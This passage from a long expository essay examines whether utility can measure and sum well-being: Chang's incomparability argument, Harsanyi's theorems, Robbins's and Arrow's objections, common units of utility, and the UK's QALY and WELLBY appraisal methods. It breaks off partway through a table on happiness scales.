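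Chang herself thinks that the hard cases are not borderline and that the options can still be compared. One of her examples is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. A really bad sculptor is comparable with Mozart, because he is clearly less creative. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, ending with Michelangelo, and argues that one small improvement cannot make a comparable sculptor incomparable with Mozart. She concludes that Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart, although he is neither more creative, less creative nor equally creative, and calls the two "on a par". In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that this is the old puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. If "comparable" is vague, a long series of harmless steps can lead from a clear case to a false conclusion.

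The argument would count against ordinal utility functions as well as cardinal ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that some writers use "incommensurable" for things we can rank without being able to say how much better one is, as someone may prefer oatmeal to cereal but not be able to say by how much. The woman with the job offer can't even rank her options, so she lacks both kinds of utility function.

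Completeness is true by definition if whatever she does counts as what she prefers, as an economist may argue, since she has to do something. But preference in this sense doesn't give utilitarians what they need. If she tosses a coin and stays, we can't infer how good either life would be for her. In 1962 the game theorist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He accepted that people fall short of the others in practice, but he doubted that rationality requires completeness at all, because it covers choices between bizarre lotteries that nobody will ever face.

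### What is left without completeness

A person with gaps in her preferences can still have a good deal of structure in them. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, use a model that represents such a person by a set of utility functions. She regards one lottery as at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set. Where the functions disagree, she reserves judgement. The woman with the job offer might have two functions, one that puts more weight on pay and one that puts more on family, together with every blend of the two:

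| Option | Utility with more weight on pay | Utility with more weight on family |
|---|---|---|
| Take the job | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Take the job with £200 more | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Stay | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| Stay, but commute to a poorly paid job | 4.0 | 4.5 |

Both functions rank the job with an extra £200 above the original offer, and both rank the commute last. Only one ranks the job above staying, and the extra £200 doesn't change that, as in the small-improvement argument. The result is a partial ranking with no best option. She can still rule out the commute, and she can turn down the original offer if the better-paid one is available.

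A partial ranking can leave her worse off. If she accepts any swap that is not definitely for the worse, she may give up the job with the extra £200 to stay, then give up staying for the original job, losing £200 a year. She can avoid this by remembering what she has already turned down, but then her choice depends on her history as well as her current options. Most decision theorists accept gaps in a ranking if they can be filled without breaking the other axioms. Hers can, since each column of the table is a consistent way of filling them.

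The main problem for utilitarianism is that her gain from taking the job is no longer a definite number, since it is positive on one function and negative on the other. Utilitarians who add her gain to other people's will get a clear answer only when the other gains are large enough to outweigh hers on every function.

### Does the scale measure well-being?

Even if someone meets all four axioms, and so has a single utility function with meaningful gaps between its values, those gaps may not measure differences in well-being. The economist John Harsanyi thought they did. In the 1950s he used von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities to argue for utilitarianism, proving that under certain conditions overall good is a sum of them. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark object that the gaps on a scale derived from attitudes to risk may not match differences in well-being.

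The traveller's scale u put Amsterdam at 0, Bangkok at 0.75 and Cardiff at 1. Now suppose that her true well-being is w, the cube of u:

| | u | w = u³ |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 0 |
| Bangkok | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Cardiff | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from Amsterdam to Bangkok | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Gain from Bangkok to Cardiff | 0.25 | 0.58 |

The two scales put every outcome in the same order. They also give the same ranking of lotteries, as long as we say that she ranks lotteries by the average of u or, equivalently, by the average of the cube root of w. They differ on which of the two gains is bigger. On w, an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam would give her an average well-being of 0.5, yet she would rather have Bangkok and a certain 0.42, so she is cautious and gives up some expected well-being for safety. On u, she is getting as much expected well-being as she can. We can't tell from any of her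 choices between lotteries which description is correct.

The difference between u and w matters once someone adds up well-being. For example, two travellers are alike in every respect, so comparing their well-being is not a problem. One is going to Amsterdam and the other to Bangkok, and a travel agent can move one of them up one step in their shared ranking of cities. If u measures well-being, the agent does more good by sending the first traveller to Bangkok, but if w does, the agent does more good by sending the second to Cardiff.

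How cautious people are about risk may not reflect how much money adds to their well-being. Stefánsson describes two people who both insist that a second £50 is worth as much to them as the first. One accepts an even bet of £100 because he enjoys gambling, and the other refuses because she detests it. Expected utility theory can represent her refusal only if we suppose that each extra pound is worth less to her, which she denies. The economist Matthew Rabin considered someone who always turns down an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100, however rich she is. He showed that if she maximises expected utility, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any amount. It is much easier to believe that she is nervous about losses than that no fortune could improve her life by as much as losing $2,000 would damage it.

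Some economists reply that utility was only ever meant to be a compact way of recording and predicting choices, not a description of anything in people's heads. This protects the theory, but it doesn't help a utilitarian, who wants the numbers to measure something worth having.

### Greaves's defence of Harsanyi

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives Harsanyi a better reply. The objection depends on "well-being" already standing for a quantity with definite gaps between its levels, so that we can ask whether u has the same gaps. Greaves doubts this. She imagines a team storing cubic packages, and one member asks whether a package that is twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. Everyone can tell which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side, twice the face area or twice the volume. Ordinary usage doesn't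 settle which, so the question has no answer until somebody chooses a meaning.

She thinks that talk of well-being was probably in the same position before decision theory. People more or less agreed on which lives were better, and on some rough facts about the gaps between them, such as that $100 does more for a person on the breadline than for the same person when comfortably off. Several scales fitted these judgments equally well. On her account, Harsanyi chose one of them and showed that, if "well-being" is understood in that way, a form of utilitarianism follows from his premises. Physicists made a similar choice when they had to decide which of two quantities in relativity theory the old word "mass" should stand for.

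Sen believed that he had an independent grasp of the gaps between welfare levels. In a dialogue he wrote about the dispute, the character who speaks for him says that his numbers "reflect my views of the welfare levels and gaps". Greaves replies that a question may have no answer even if we feel sure that it has one. She does not claim that a quantity is meaningless unless there is a procedure for measuring it, since that would rule out much of physics.

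Sen and Weymark therefore need a scale of well-being that has well-defined gaps and doesn't depend on risk. Greaves considers three candidates. If well-being is happiness, we might count the distinct levels of happiness between two states, but there could be many more levels between two states near the top of the scale than between two lower states that we would judge equally far apart. We might use whatever happiness depends on in the brain, such as the firing rate of certain neurons, but nobody knows whether that would give a sensible scale. Or we might add up separate scores for health, housing, education and so on, but this works only if the value of each doesn't depend on the others, and it usually does. The scale based on risk at least reflects how much a difference in well-being matters to a person's life, because it measures the difference by the risks worth taking to secure it.

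Harsanyi needs less, but he does need the axioms to hold. Greaves applies them to what is better for a person, not to what the person chooses, so the Allais choices and preference reversals do not directly refute Harsanyi. The small-improvement argument does threaten his position, because it is about which life is better. If the woman's two lives really cannot be ranked, the theorem lacks the complete ordering it requires, and Harsanyi can have at most a set of utility scales.

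Greaves's reply also allows for disagreement about what the travel agent should do. Harsanyi's ranking favours the traveller bound for Amsterdam, and someone who prefers the scale w can describe the same ranking as adding up cube roots of well-being, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off. If they differ only in how they describe the ranking, their disagreement is verbal. But someone who thinks the agent should send the other traveller to Cardiff disagrees with Harsanyi about what to do, and has to say which of his premises is false. Choosing a scale cannot settle that disagreement. It also cannot settle what the agent should do when the travellers are not alike, because each person's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit.

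## Can one person's utility be added to another's?

Suppose Ann and Ben must jointly choose option A or B. Ann's utility is 10 for A and 4 for B, while Ben's is 2 for A and 5 for B. The total is 12 for A and 9 for B, so a utilitarian would choose A. But the unit of each person's utility scale is arbitrary, so we can multiply Ben's numbers by 3, to 6 and 15, and still represent the same preferences. The totals are now 16 for A and 19 for B, so a utilitarian would choose B.

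The choice of unit can change which option has the higher total, but the choice of zero cannot, because adding 100 to Ben's numbers would add 100 to both totals. Moving from B to A, Ann gains 6 and Ben loses 3. If we multiply Ben's scale by k, he loses 3k, so A has the higher total when k is less than 2, and B does when k is more than 2. Ann's and Ben's preferences don't determine what k should be.

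### Robbins's objection

The economist Lionel Robbins made the classic case against comparing utility between people in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He was attacking the popular argument that taking money from the rich to give to the poor must raise total utility, because an extra pound is worth less to a person the more he has and so must be worth less to a rich man than to a poor one. Robbins accepted that a pound's value diminishes within one person's choices, but denied that this tells us how much a pound is worth to a rich man compared with a poor one.

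Economists can find out whether a man prefers one good to another at certain prices by asking him or watching what he buys. They have no similar test for comparing the satisfaction one man gets from £1,000 with the satisfaction another gets from £2,000. Each man may insist that he gets more from his last pound, but a blood test would not measure satisfaction, and neither man can look into the other's mind. Robbins imagined someone from another civilisation who claimed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. Robbins wrote that we might find this hateful, but "we could not show that he was wrong in any objective sense".

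Robbins still thought governments should consider the poor. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes a 1938 comment in which he describes his own politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and calls it "morally revolting" to leave equality out of most political calculations. He only wanted economists to state openly that a transfer to the poor raises total satisfaction if people are assumed to have an equal capacity for it. He thought the reasons for this assumption were more ethical than scientific. In the same comment, reprinted in a later collection as Robbins (1997), *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he calls the practical implications of the dispute "very slender".

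Robbins's examples show that we can't check comparisons between people the way we check one person's preferences, but there may still be a fact about whose gain is greater. If there is, the utilitarian sum exists even though nobody can work it out precisely. We can't directly confirm that other people feel pain, either. We infer it from their behaviour and from their having bodies much like ours, and the same evidence supports rough judgements about how much pain they feel. Robbins could reply that this inference assumes that similar bodies produce similar feelings, which is close to the assumption he wanted economists to admit. But anyone who believes that other people feel anything relies on it, so it looks more like a factual assumption than an ethical one. It becomes less reliable as people's lives become less alike.

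### Ranking outcomes without comparisons

Another response is to rank outcomes for society using only each person's own ranking. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of doing this can meet four modest conditions when there are at least three options:

- *Unrestricted domain*: whatever preferences people have, the method produces a complete and transitive ranking.
- *Pareto*: if everyone prefers A to B, society ranks A above B.
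- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: society's ranking of A and B depends only on people's preferences between A and B.
- *Non-dictatorship*: nobody's preferences prevail whatever everyone else prefers.

Majority voting fails the first condition. Suppose one voter ranks three options in the order x, y, z, another ranks them y, z, x, and a third ranks them z, x, y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

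Amartya Sen reopened the question in 1970 by letting the method use utility numbers and asking which statements about those numbers are meaningful. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, see richer and more comparable information as the most promising way to escape Arrow's result. Sen proved that cardinal utility alone does not help. If Ann's scale can't be compared with anyone else's, we can rescale her 10 and 4 to 1 and 0, or to 1,000 and 0, so the two numbers show only that she prefers A. Her scale can show how strong that preference is only if we bring in a third option, which Arrow's independence condition rules out.

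Comparing utility between people helps, and which rules remain possible depends on what we can compare. The table covers only rules that treat people alike and otherwise meet Arrow's conditions.

| What we can compare | A statement that then makes sense | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Ann prefers A to B" | None |
| Levels | "Ann is better off in A than Ben is in B" | Judge each outcome by the person at one fixed position, such as the worst off |
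| Units | "Ann gains more from A than Ben loses" | Add up everyone's utility |
| Levels and units | Both of the last two statements | Take the average utility and adjust it for inequality |

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved the result about units in 1977. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts 2006) surveys the other results, several of which Roberts proved himself. If we can compare only levels of utility, and we require that a worse-off person count for at least as much as a better-off one, the rule has to focus on the worst off. This resembles the philosopher John Rawls's principle, though Rawls was concerned with goods such as income and liberty, not utility.

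Even when we can compare both levels and units, the choice of rules is narrower than it sounds. Roberts imagines a society of two people that regards utilities of 10 and 10 as exactly as good as 8 and 14. Since the unit is arbitrary, the society must also regard 10 and 10 as exactly as good as 9 and 12, where the departures from equality are half as big, and as 6 and 18, where they are twice as big. A general formula for such rules appears in Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*:

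W = ū + g(u₁ − ū, …, uₙ − ū)

Here ū is average utility, and g is any function whose value doubles when all its inputs double. One rule of this kind gives two-thirds of the weight to the average and one-third to the lowest utility, and scores all four of Roberts's outcomes at 10. But no rule of this kind can raise the rate at which it penalizes inequality as inequality grows, or treat inequality differently when everyone is destitute than when everyone is rich. A rule that adds up cube roots of utility can do both, but it also needs utility to have a meaningful zero, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains.

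### From a common unit to a sum

The result about units matters most to utilitarians. It needs a slightly stronger Pareto condition, on which society is indifferent if everyone is, and prefers an outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody. The argument then has four steps for Ann and Ben:

1. The ranking of A and B depends only on Ann's and Ben's utilities in A and in B. Independence rules out other options, and the Pareto condition rules out any other feature of the outcomes that leaves both people indifferent.
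2. Since we can't compare levels, we may add or subtract a constant on either person's scale without changing the ranking.
3. Outcomes with equal totals are equally good. Take 10 for Ann and 2 for Ben, against 4 for Ann and 8 for Ben. Subtract 4 from Ann's numbers and 2 from Ben's. The outcomes become 6 and 0 against 0 and 6, which are mirror images, so a rule that treats people alike must rank them equally.
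4. Option B, with 4 for Ann and 5 for Ben, is worse than 4 and 8, because Ben has less and Ann has the same. But 4 and 8 is exactly as good as option A, so A is better than B.

The same steps work for any two outcomes with different totals. For larger groups, we can shift utility between two people at a time.

The argument depends most on step 2, where subtracting 4 from Ann's scale discards any information about whether she was already better off than Ben. Someone who thinks this information matters will reject the step and say that society should compare levels of utility too. So the theorem shows only that someone who can compare gains and losses, but nothing else, must add them up.

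Ranking gains and losses by size is not enough, either. Suppose we know that Ann gains more from an option than Ben loses, and that Ben loses more than Carla does. Ann might gain 5 while Ben loses 4 and Carla loses 3, which is a net loss, or she might gain 10 while they lose 2 and 1, which is a net gain. Roberts proves that if a rule uses only the ranking of gains and losses between the two options being compared, it can meet Arrow's conditions only by giving two people equal weight and ignoring everyone else. To add gains and losses, we need numbers for them, which we can get only by comparing them with the gains and losses that many other options would bring.

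### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

John Harsanyi reached a sum by a different route in 1955. He made three assumptions. Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Society's ranking of lotteries satisfies them too. And society follows the Pareto condition, so it is indifferent between two lotteries if everyone is, and prefers one if everyone does. He proved that society must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum:

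W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

By the Pareto condition, society's utility, W, depends only on people's utilities. For each person and for society, the utility of an even chance of two outcomes is the average of the two outcomes' utilities. So when each person's utility is the average of their utilities for two outcomes, W must be the average of its values for those outcomes. Only a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking of outcomes, has this property.

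The theorem doesn't determine the weights. In the example of Ann and Ben, weights of 1 and 1 favour A, weights of 1 and 3 favour B, and both pairs satisfy every assumption. Requiring equal weights doesn't help, because "equal weight" means nothing until we have fixed the units. If we triple Ben's scale and cut his weight to a third, W doesn't change.

Harsanyi avoids Arrow's conclusion because his theorem applies to one set of preferences at a time, so the weights can change whenever somebody's preferences change. Apart from the Sen–Weymark objection that his utilities may not measure well-being, critics have mainly attacked his assumption that society's ranking follows expected-utility theory. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that society may be indifferent between giving a benefit to Ann and giving it to Ben, yet prefer to toss a coin because that gives both a fair chance. An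 expected-utility ranking can't include that preference unless we count the fairness of the toss as part of the outcome.

### Choosing the weights

In 1953, Harsanyi offered one way to choose the weights. He imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of becoming each person in society, with that person's tastes and circumstances. If the observer follows expected utility theory, she will rank outcomes by average utility, which gives everyone the same weight.

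But the observer needs one scale that covers both becoming Ann and becoming Ben. With the original numbers, A is worth an average of 6 to her and B is worth 4.5. With Ben's scale tripled, A is worth 8 and B is worth 9.5. To choose between these scales, she has to decide whether she would rather be Ann in A than Ben in B, and at what odds she would gamble between such outcomes. Harsanyi thought that people who fully understood the causes of one another's tastes would agree about this. If they wouldn't, different observers will weight Ann's and Ben's utilities differently. The thought experiment explains why someone who can already make these comparisons should give everyone equal weight, but it doesn't supply the comparisons.

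Another method, called relative utilitarianism, is to score each person's worst option 0 and best option 1, then add the scores. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, show that it follows from Harsanyi's assumptions, equal treatment of people, and a weaker version of one of Arrow's restrictions on information. To explain why they weaken that restriction, they use an example from David Pearce. Four kindergarten children each get 1,001 toys under option x and 1,000 under option y, while a fifth child dies under x but not under y. If we look only at who prefers which, x wins four to one. To see that the extra toy is trivial, we have to consider other possibilities, such as each of the four children dying instead. If every child's scale runs from death to 1,001 toys, the extra toy adds very little to a child's score, and y wins.

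The result then depends on which possibilities we include. With only A and B available, Ann and Ben each have one option at 1 and the other at 0, so the totals are equal. In fact, with two options the method simply counts votes. Adding a third option, C, can tip the balance either way:

| Ann's utility for C | Ben's utility for C | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
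| −8 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.67 |

Nobody would choose C in either case. But an option that is terrible for Ben stretches his scale, so the difference between A and B looks small for him and A wins. An option that is terrible for Ann stretches hers instead, and B wins. Under Peitler and Schlag's theorems, the planner can scale over the options available now or over all the options possible in the setting. The second method keeps the ranking stable when options become unavailable, but somebody has to decide which disasters count as possible.

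Other ways of scaling have the same weakness. An online post, *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons*, tries rescaling everyone's utilities to have the same standard deviation, or spread. One person's utilities for options X, Y and Z are 0, 1 and 3, and another's are 0, 2 and 1. After rescaling, Z has a higher total than Y, 3.63 to 3.25. But if X, which both people like least, is impossible and the utilities are rescaled without it, Y and Z tie.

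In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman objected on moral grounds to scaling each person's utility from 0 at their worst outcome to 1 at their best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection with one person who is content with cheap food and another who is satisfied only by caviar. Both score 1 when they get what they most want, and it is not obviously fair to treat their satisfaction as equal.

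Matt and colleagues apply a related idea to households whose solar panels produce more power than the local grid can take. Their rule gives each household the same fraction of the distance between a fallback and the most it could get, without assuming that a kilowatt is worth the same to every household. Suppose that two households could generate 4 and 10 kilowatts and the grid can accept 7 in all. If the fallback is zero, each generates half its potential, or 2 and 5 kilowatts. If the fallback is instead the 2 kilowatts that each household uses itself, they generate 2.6 and 4.4. The rule avoids comparing utilities, but the operator must still choose the fallback, and that choice shifts power from one household to the other.

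Examples like this make it hard to say whether a good social ranking requires comparisons between people. Baccelli (2022) argues in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* that the claim that it does is false if read narrowly but acceptable in a revised form.

### An outside unit

We can compare the lengths of two tables because one ruler measures both. In 1957 the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa remarked that we seem to have no "outside thing" that could do the same for utility. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, set out what such a thing would have to be like. It is a change that we can describe without mentioning anybody's preferences, that we can make in larger or smaller amounts, and that adds the same amount to everyone's utility wherever we start:

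u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

Here x is an outcome, and φₜ(x) is the same outcome after t units of the change. Money would be such a unit if each extra pound added the same amount to everyone's utility, however rich they were. The theory also allows less obvious units, such as a given percentage increase in the quantity of every good.

A group's utilities have a common unit only if, at every possible outcome, some small change would raise everyone's utility at the same rate. If, at some outcome, no change would please both Ann and Ben, their utilities have no common unit.

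In Robbins's caste example, suppose that a member of the higher caste has the same preferences as a member of the lower one but claims ten times the utility. A change that adds 1 to the lower figure adds 10 to the higher, so the two scales have no common unit. On Caradonna and Raines's approach, people with identical preferences must have the same utility function, apart from an added constant. This rules out the caste claim by definition but doesn't refute it. Caradonna and Raines say that their utilities need not reflect what anyone feels, and that the theory identifies only when a planner can consistently treat utilities as if they were on one scale.

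Caradonna and Raines's main result about planners is that one who uses a common unit, and otherwise follows Arrow's conditions in the stronger form, must add up utilities. A common unit allows the planner to compare gains and losses but not levels, because adding a constant to Ann's utility doesn't change the unit. D'Aspremont and Gevers's theorem assumes exactly this information, and Caradonna and Raines follow its proof closely, but they had to check that the argument still works when the rule covers only groups whose utilities share a unit. Arrow once said that he would like to be a utilitarian but asked, "What are those objects we are adding up?" Caradonna and Raines answer that they are amounts of the common unit.

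A group may have many common units of utility, and the totals depend on which one the planner uses. Suppose a fund can either guarantee Ann and Ben £50 each or offer an even chance that both get £100 or both get nothing. On a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for £100, £50 is worth 0.9 to Ann, who is cautious, and 0.2 to Ben, who likes a gamble.

| Common unit | Total for £50 | Total for the gamble |
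|---|---|---|
| Moving probability from nothing to £100 | 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Moving probability from nothing to £50 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.56 + 2.5 = 3.06 |
| Raising the chances of £50 and £100 by the same percentage | log 0.9 + log 0.2 = −1.71 | log 0.5 + log 0.5 = −1.39 |

The first unit gives the same ranking as scaling everyone from 0 to 1, with the certain £50 above the gamble. The second gives one of the many sets of weights that Harsanyi's theorem allows. It ranks the gamble higher, because £50 raises Ben's utility so little on his original scale that using it as the unit multiplies his numbers by five. The third leads to a rule named after the mathematician John Nash, which multiplies people's gains over the worst outcome instead of adding them. Caradonna and Raines prove that, for groups with sufficiently varied preferences between lotteries, every common unit is one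 of these kinds or a mixture of them. They accept that choosing between units requires further economic or moral reasons.

Their tax example shows that the choice can reverse a policy decision. Two goods, food and fuel, each cost 1, and three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2. The government wants to raise 0.01 in revenue by taxing either food or fuel, which would increase the price of food by about 0.43% or the price of fuel by about 0.59%.

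| Household | Income | Share spent on food | Loss from food tax (common unit) | Loss from fuel tax (common unit) | Loss from food tax (money measure) | Loss from fuel tax (money measure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 2 | 80% | 0.35 | 0.12 | 1.16 | 0.39 |
| Total | 4 | | 0.65 | 0.88 | 1.55 | 1.31 |

The common unit is a percentage increase in everything a household consumes, so the losses in the first pair are percentages. On this measure, the food tax does less harm. The money measure, which is standard in economics, is the amount of money a household would need, at some fixed set of prices, to be as well off as it is now. Here food costs twice as much as fuel at the fixed prices, and the losses are in hundredths of a unit of income. On this measure, the fuel tax does less harm. Caradonna and Raines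 show that the three money measures have no common unit, even though all are in money at the same prices, and they call the sum of the measures incoherent.

This is a good argument against adding up the money measures, but it is less clear that it settles which tax is better. The common unit counts a 1% loss for a household with an income of 2 as equal to a 1% loss for a household with an income of 1, and so treats a pound as worth half as much to the richer household. Many people would accept that, but it is a judgement about fairness or well-being built into the unit. Economists make the same kind of judgement openly when they give poorer people larger welfare weights. Robbins's demand that economists state their assumption still applies, now to the choice of unit.

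### Partial comparability

So far we have treated k, the number by which we multiply Ben's scale, as either known or completely unknown. Sen suggested in 1970 that we usually know k roughly, though not exactly. He later gave the example of the emperor Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined losses of the other Romans. Suppose that on some provisional scales Nero gains 100 and each of 1,000 Romans loses 10. The fire does more good than harm only if Nero's unit is worth more than a hundred times theirs, and we can reject that without knowing the exact ratio.

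Sen considers every way of scaling people's utilities that we can't rule out, and ranks one outcome above another only if its total is larger under all of them. He describes our uncertainty with a number b between 0 and 1, the lowest ratio we allow between any two people's scaling factors. For Ann and Ben, if b is 0.6, k lies between 0.6 and about 1.67, so it is always below 2 and A ranks higher. If b is 0.4, k could be as high as 2.5, so we can't rank the two outcomes. When b is 1, we can rank every pair of outcomes by total utility, and as b approaches 0, we can rank only the pairs on which nobody disagrees.

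If we fill the gaps by averaging over the possible values of k, the result depends on whose unit we hold fixed. Suppose that k is equally likely to be 1 or 4. In Ann's units, A is ahead by 3 or behind by 6, so on average it is behind by 1.5. In Ben's units, A is ahead by 3 or behind by 1.5, so on average it is ahead by 0.75. The online post on utility comparisons describes the same problem for one person who is unsure how strong her own preferences are. Sen's method avoids this because whether A is ahead for a given k doesn't depend on whose units we use. But it leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, as with the woman who could not rank a new job against staying near her parents.

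### Two people or two thousand

The strongest form of Robbins's objection rules out adding utilities even for two people, so it does not help a critic who still wants to weigh consequences in local choices. Partial comparability gives that critic a better argument. On this view, we know roughly how much things matter to our friends and neighbours but know much less about strangers, so comparability (b) is high in small groups and falls as groups grow.

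Having more people involved doesn't by itself make the problem worse, however, and can make it easier. In the example of the wider road, 1,000 commuters each gain 2 units and 50 residents each lose 30. Suppose each person's true unit varies at random between half and one and a half times what we assumed. The errors largely cancel across so many people, so the verdict in favor of the road is practically certain to be right. If instead one commuter gained 20 and one resident lost 15, the same errors would make the verdict wrong about a quarter of the time.

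The errors don't cancel if they all point the same way. If every resident's loss is a third larger than we assumed, the total loss is 2,000, which equals the gain, and having more residents would not make the errors cancel. Such errors are likely when the gainers differ systematically from the losers, as the rich differ from the poor or people living now from people born centuries later. Large-scale choices often benefit one such group at the expense of another, but so can a local choice between a healthy person and a disabled one.

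Small groups also have the advantage that they can bargain, which doesn't require comparing anyone's utilities. If Ann wants A badly enough, she can offer to do Ben's share of the cooking for a month, and if he accepts, both of them prefer A with that arrangement to B. Two people can often settle matters like this, but a government can't ask fifty thousand residents what they would accept, and nobody can bargain with people who don't yet exist. This may be partly why weighing consequences seems to work well between friends. But when friends settle a matter by bargaining, their agreement justifies the result, not the total utility.

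## How well can well-being be measured in practice?

A government that cannot bargain with fifty thousand residents needs another way to weigh their gains against their losses. Economists have developed two units for this, one for health and one for life satisfaction, and UK officials use both. Neither unit comes from people's choices between lotteries, so neither requires anyone to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. But officials add up each unit across people, which makes sense only if one unit represents the same amount of well-being for everyone.

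### Quality-adjusted life years

A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life in full health. A year in worse health counts as a fraction of a QALY, and the fraction depends on the patient's answers to a questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L. The questionnaire asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, with five possible answers for each, from no problems to extreme problems. A patient with slight difficulty walking, moderate pain and no other problems has the code 21131, with one digit for each answer.

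A scoring table, or value set, turns each code into a number, with 1 for full health and 0 for a state as bad as death. The numbers come from the general public. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan et al., 2026) reports the newest UK table, based on interviews with 1,200 adults about 102 health states. The interviews used the time trade-off method, in which people choose between a longer life in poor health and a shorter one in full health. Someone who finds ten years in state 21131 as good as eight years in full health gives that state a score of 0.8. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the answers to produce scores for all 3,125 codes.

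Suppose a new arthritis drug raises a patient's score from 0.6 to 0.7 for four years. The gain is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 QALYs. If the drug costs £10,000 more than the existing treatment, the extra cost is £25,000 per QALY. A drug that gives someone with a score of 0.8 six more months of life also gains 0.4 QALYs, so the two gains count as equal.

Time trade-off answers can reflect things other than health. A woman who badly wants to attend a grandchild's wedding in nine years may refuse to give up more than one of her ten years, however much pain she is in, and her answer will make her pain look mild. Researchers cannot check their scores against the true ones because there is no gold standard for either the methods or the results, as the health economist Brouwer notes in advice on valuing the EQ-5D-5L.

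This matters when two tables of scores differ. The old UK scores came from a shorter questionnaire and from interviews in the 1990s. ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) describes a study in which Aline Navega Biz and colleagues applied the new scores to 39 past decisions by NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service on which treatments are worth their cost. The QALY gains from cancer drugs rose by 12.5% on average. For other drugs that improve quality of life without extending life, the gains fell by 37.5%. A fall of that size would cut the arthritis drug's gain from 0.4 to 0.25 QALYs and raise its cost per QALY from £25,000 to £40,000, although its effects would not have changed. NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new scores, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* by the ABPI, the pharmaceutical industry's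 trade association.

An arthritis drug that cost £40,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) would probably be too expensive. NICE (2026) announced in April that its standard threshold had risen from between £20,000 and £30,000 per QALY to between £25,000 and £35,000. The government had agreed to the increase in a trade deal on medicines with the United States, according to a health minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs* (2026). For very rare diseases, NICE can accept £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, because it is difficult to develop drugs for so few patients. The threshold therefore shows what the government will pay for a QALY in particular circumstances, not how much a year of health adds to anyone's well-being.

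### Life satisfaction and the WELLBY

The second unit is based on a survey question such as "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", which people answer on a scale from 0 to 10. To estimate the effect of an event, researchers usually compare the answers of people who experienced it with those of similar people who did not, rather than asking people how much it changed their lives. If people who join a training programme average 7.1 and similar people who don't join average 6.9, the estimated effect is 0.2 points.

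A well-being year, or WELLBY, is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. A programme that raises participants' life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years therefore produces 0.4 WELLBYs per participant. The UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal supplementary Green Book guidance*, which the Treasury published in 2021, recommends a value of £13,000 per WELLBY in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. At £13,000, the programme is worth £5,200 per participant. Analysts can also compare programmes by their cost per WELLBY, without putting a monetary value on the benefits. In one of the guidance's examples, eight weeks of support costs £2,000 per person and produces 0.63 WELLBYs, while a twelve-week group activity costs £550 and produces 0.55. The group activity costs £1,000 per WELLBY, and the other programme costs more than three times as much.

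The £13,000 is a compromise between the two ends of a range. According to *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*, the lower end is meant to fit the Treasury's existing value for a QALY, and the upper end comes from research on what people would pay for greater life satisfaction. The current edition of the Treasury's handbook, *The Green Book (2026)*, keeps the WELLBY and directs analysts to the supplementary guidance for its value. Officials use it to value, for example, the benefit of having a job beyond the wage, which the 2021 guidance puts at 0.46 points, or £5,980 a year.

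According to the same guidance, such sums rest on the assumptions that going from 3 to 4 adds as much well-being as going from 7 to 8, and that a one-point change means the same for everybody. Utilitarians need the second assumption, called unit comparability, to add gains and losses across people. Researchers have tested both assumptions.

### Relabelling the steps

The economists Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, attacked the first assumption. Survey answers show only which step of a scale each person chose, and the numbers that researchers attach to the steps are a convention. Suppose that 100 people in each of two towns say how happy they are:

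| Town | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if the steps are 1, 2, 3 | Average if the steps are 1, 2.5, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 80 | 10 | 2.00 | 2.40 |
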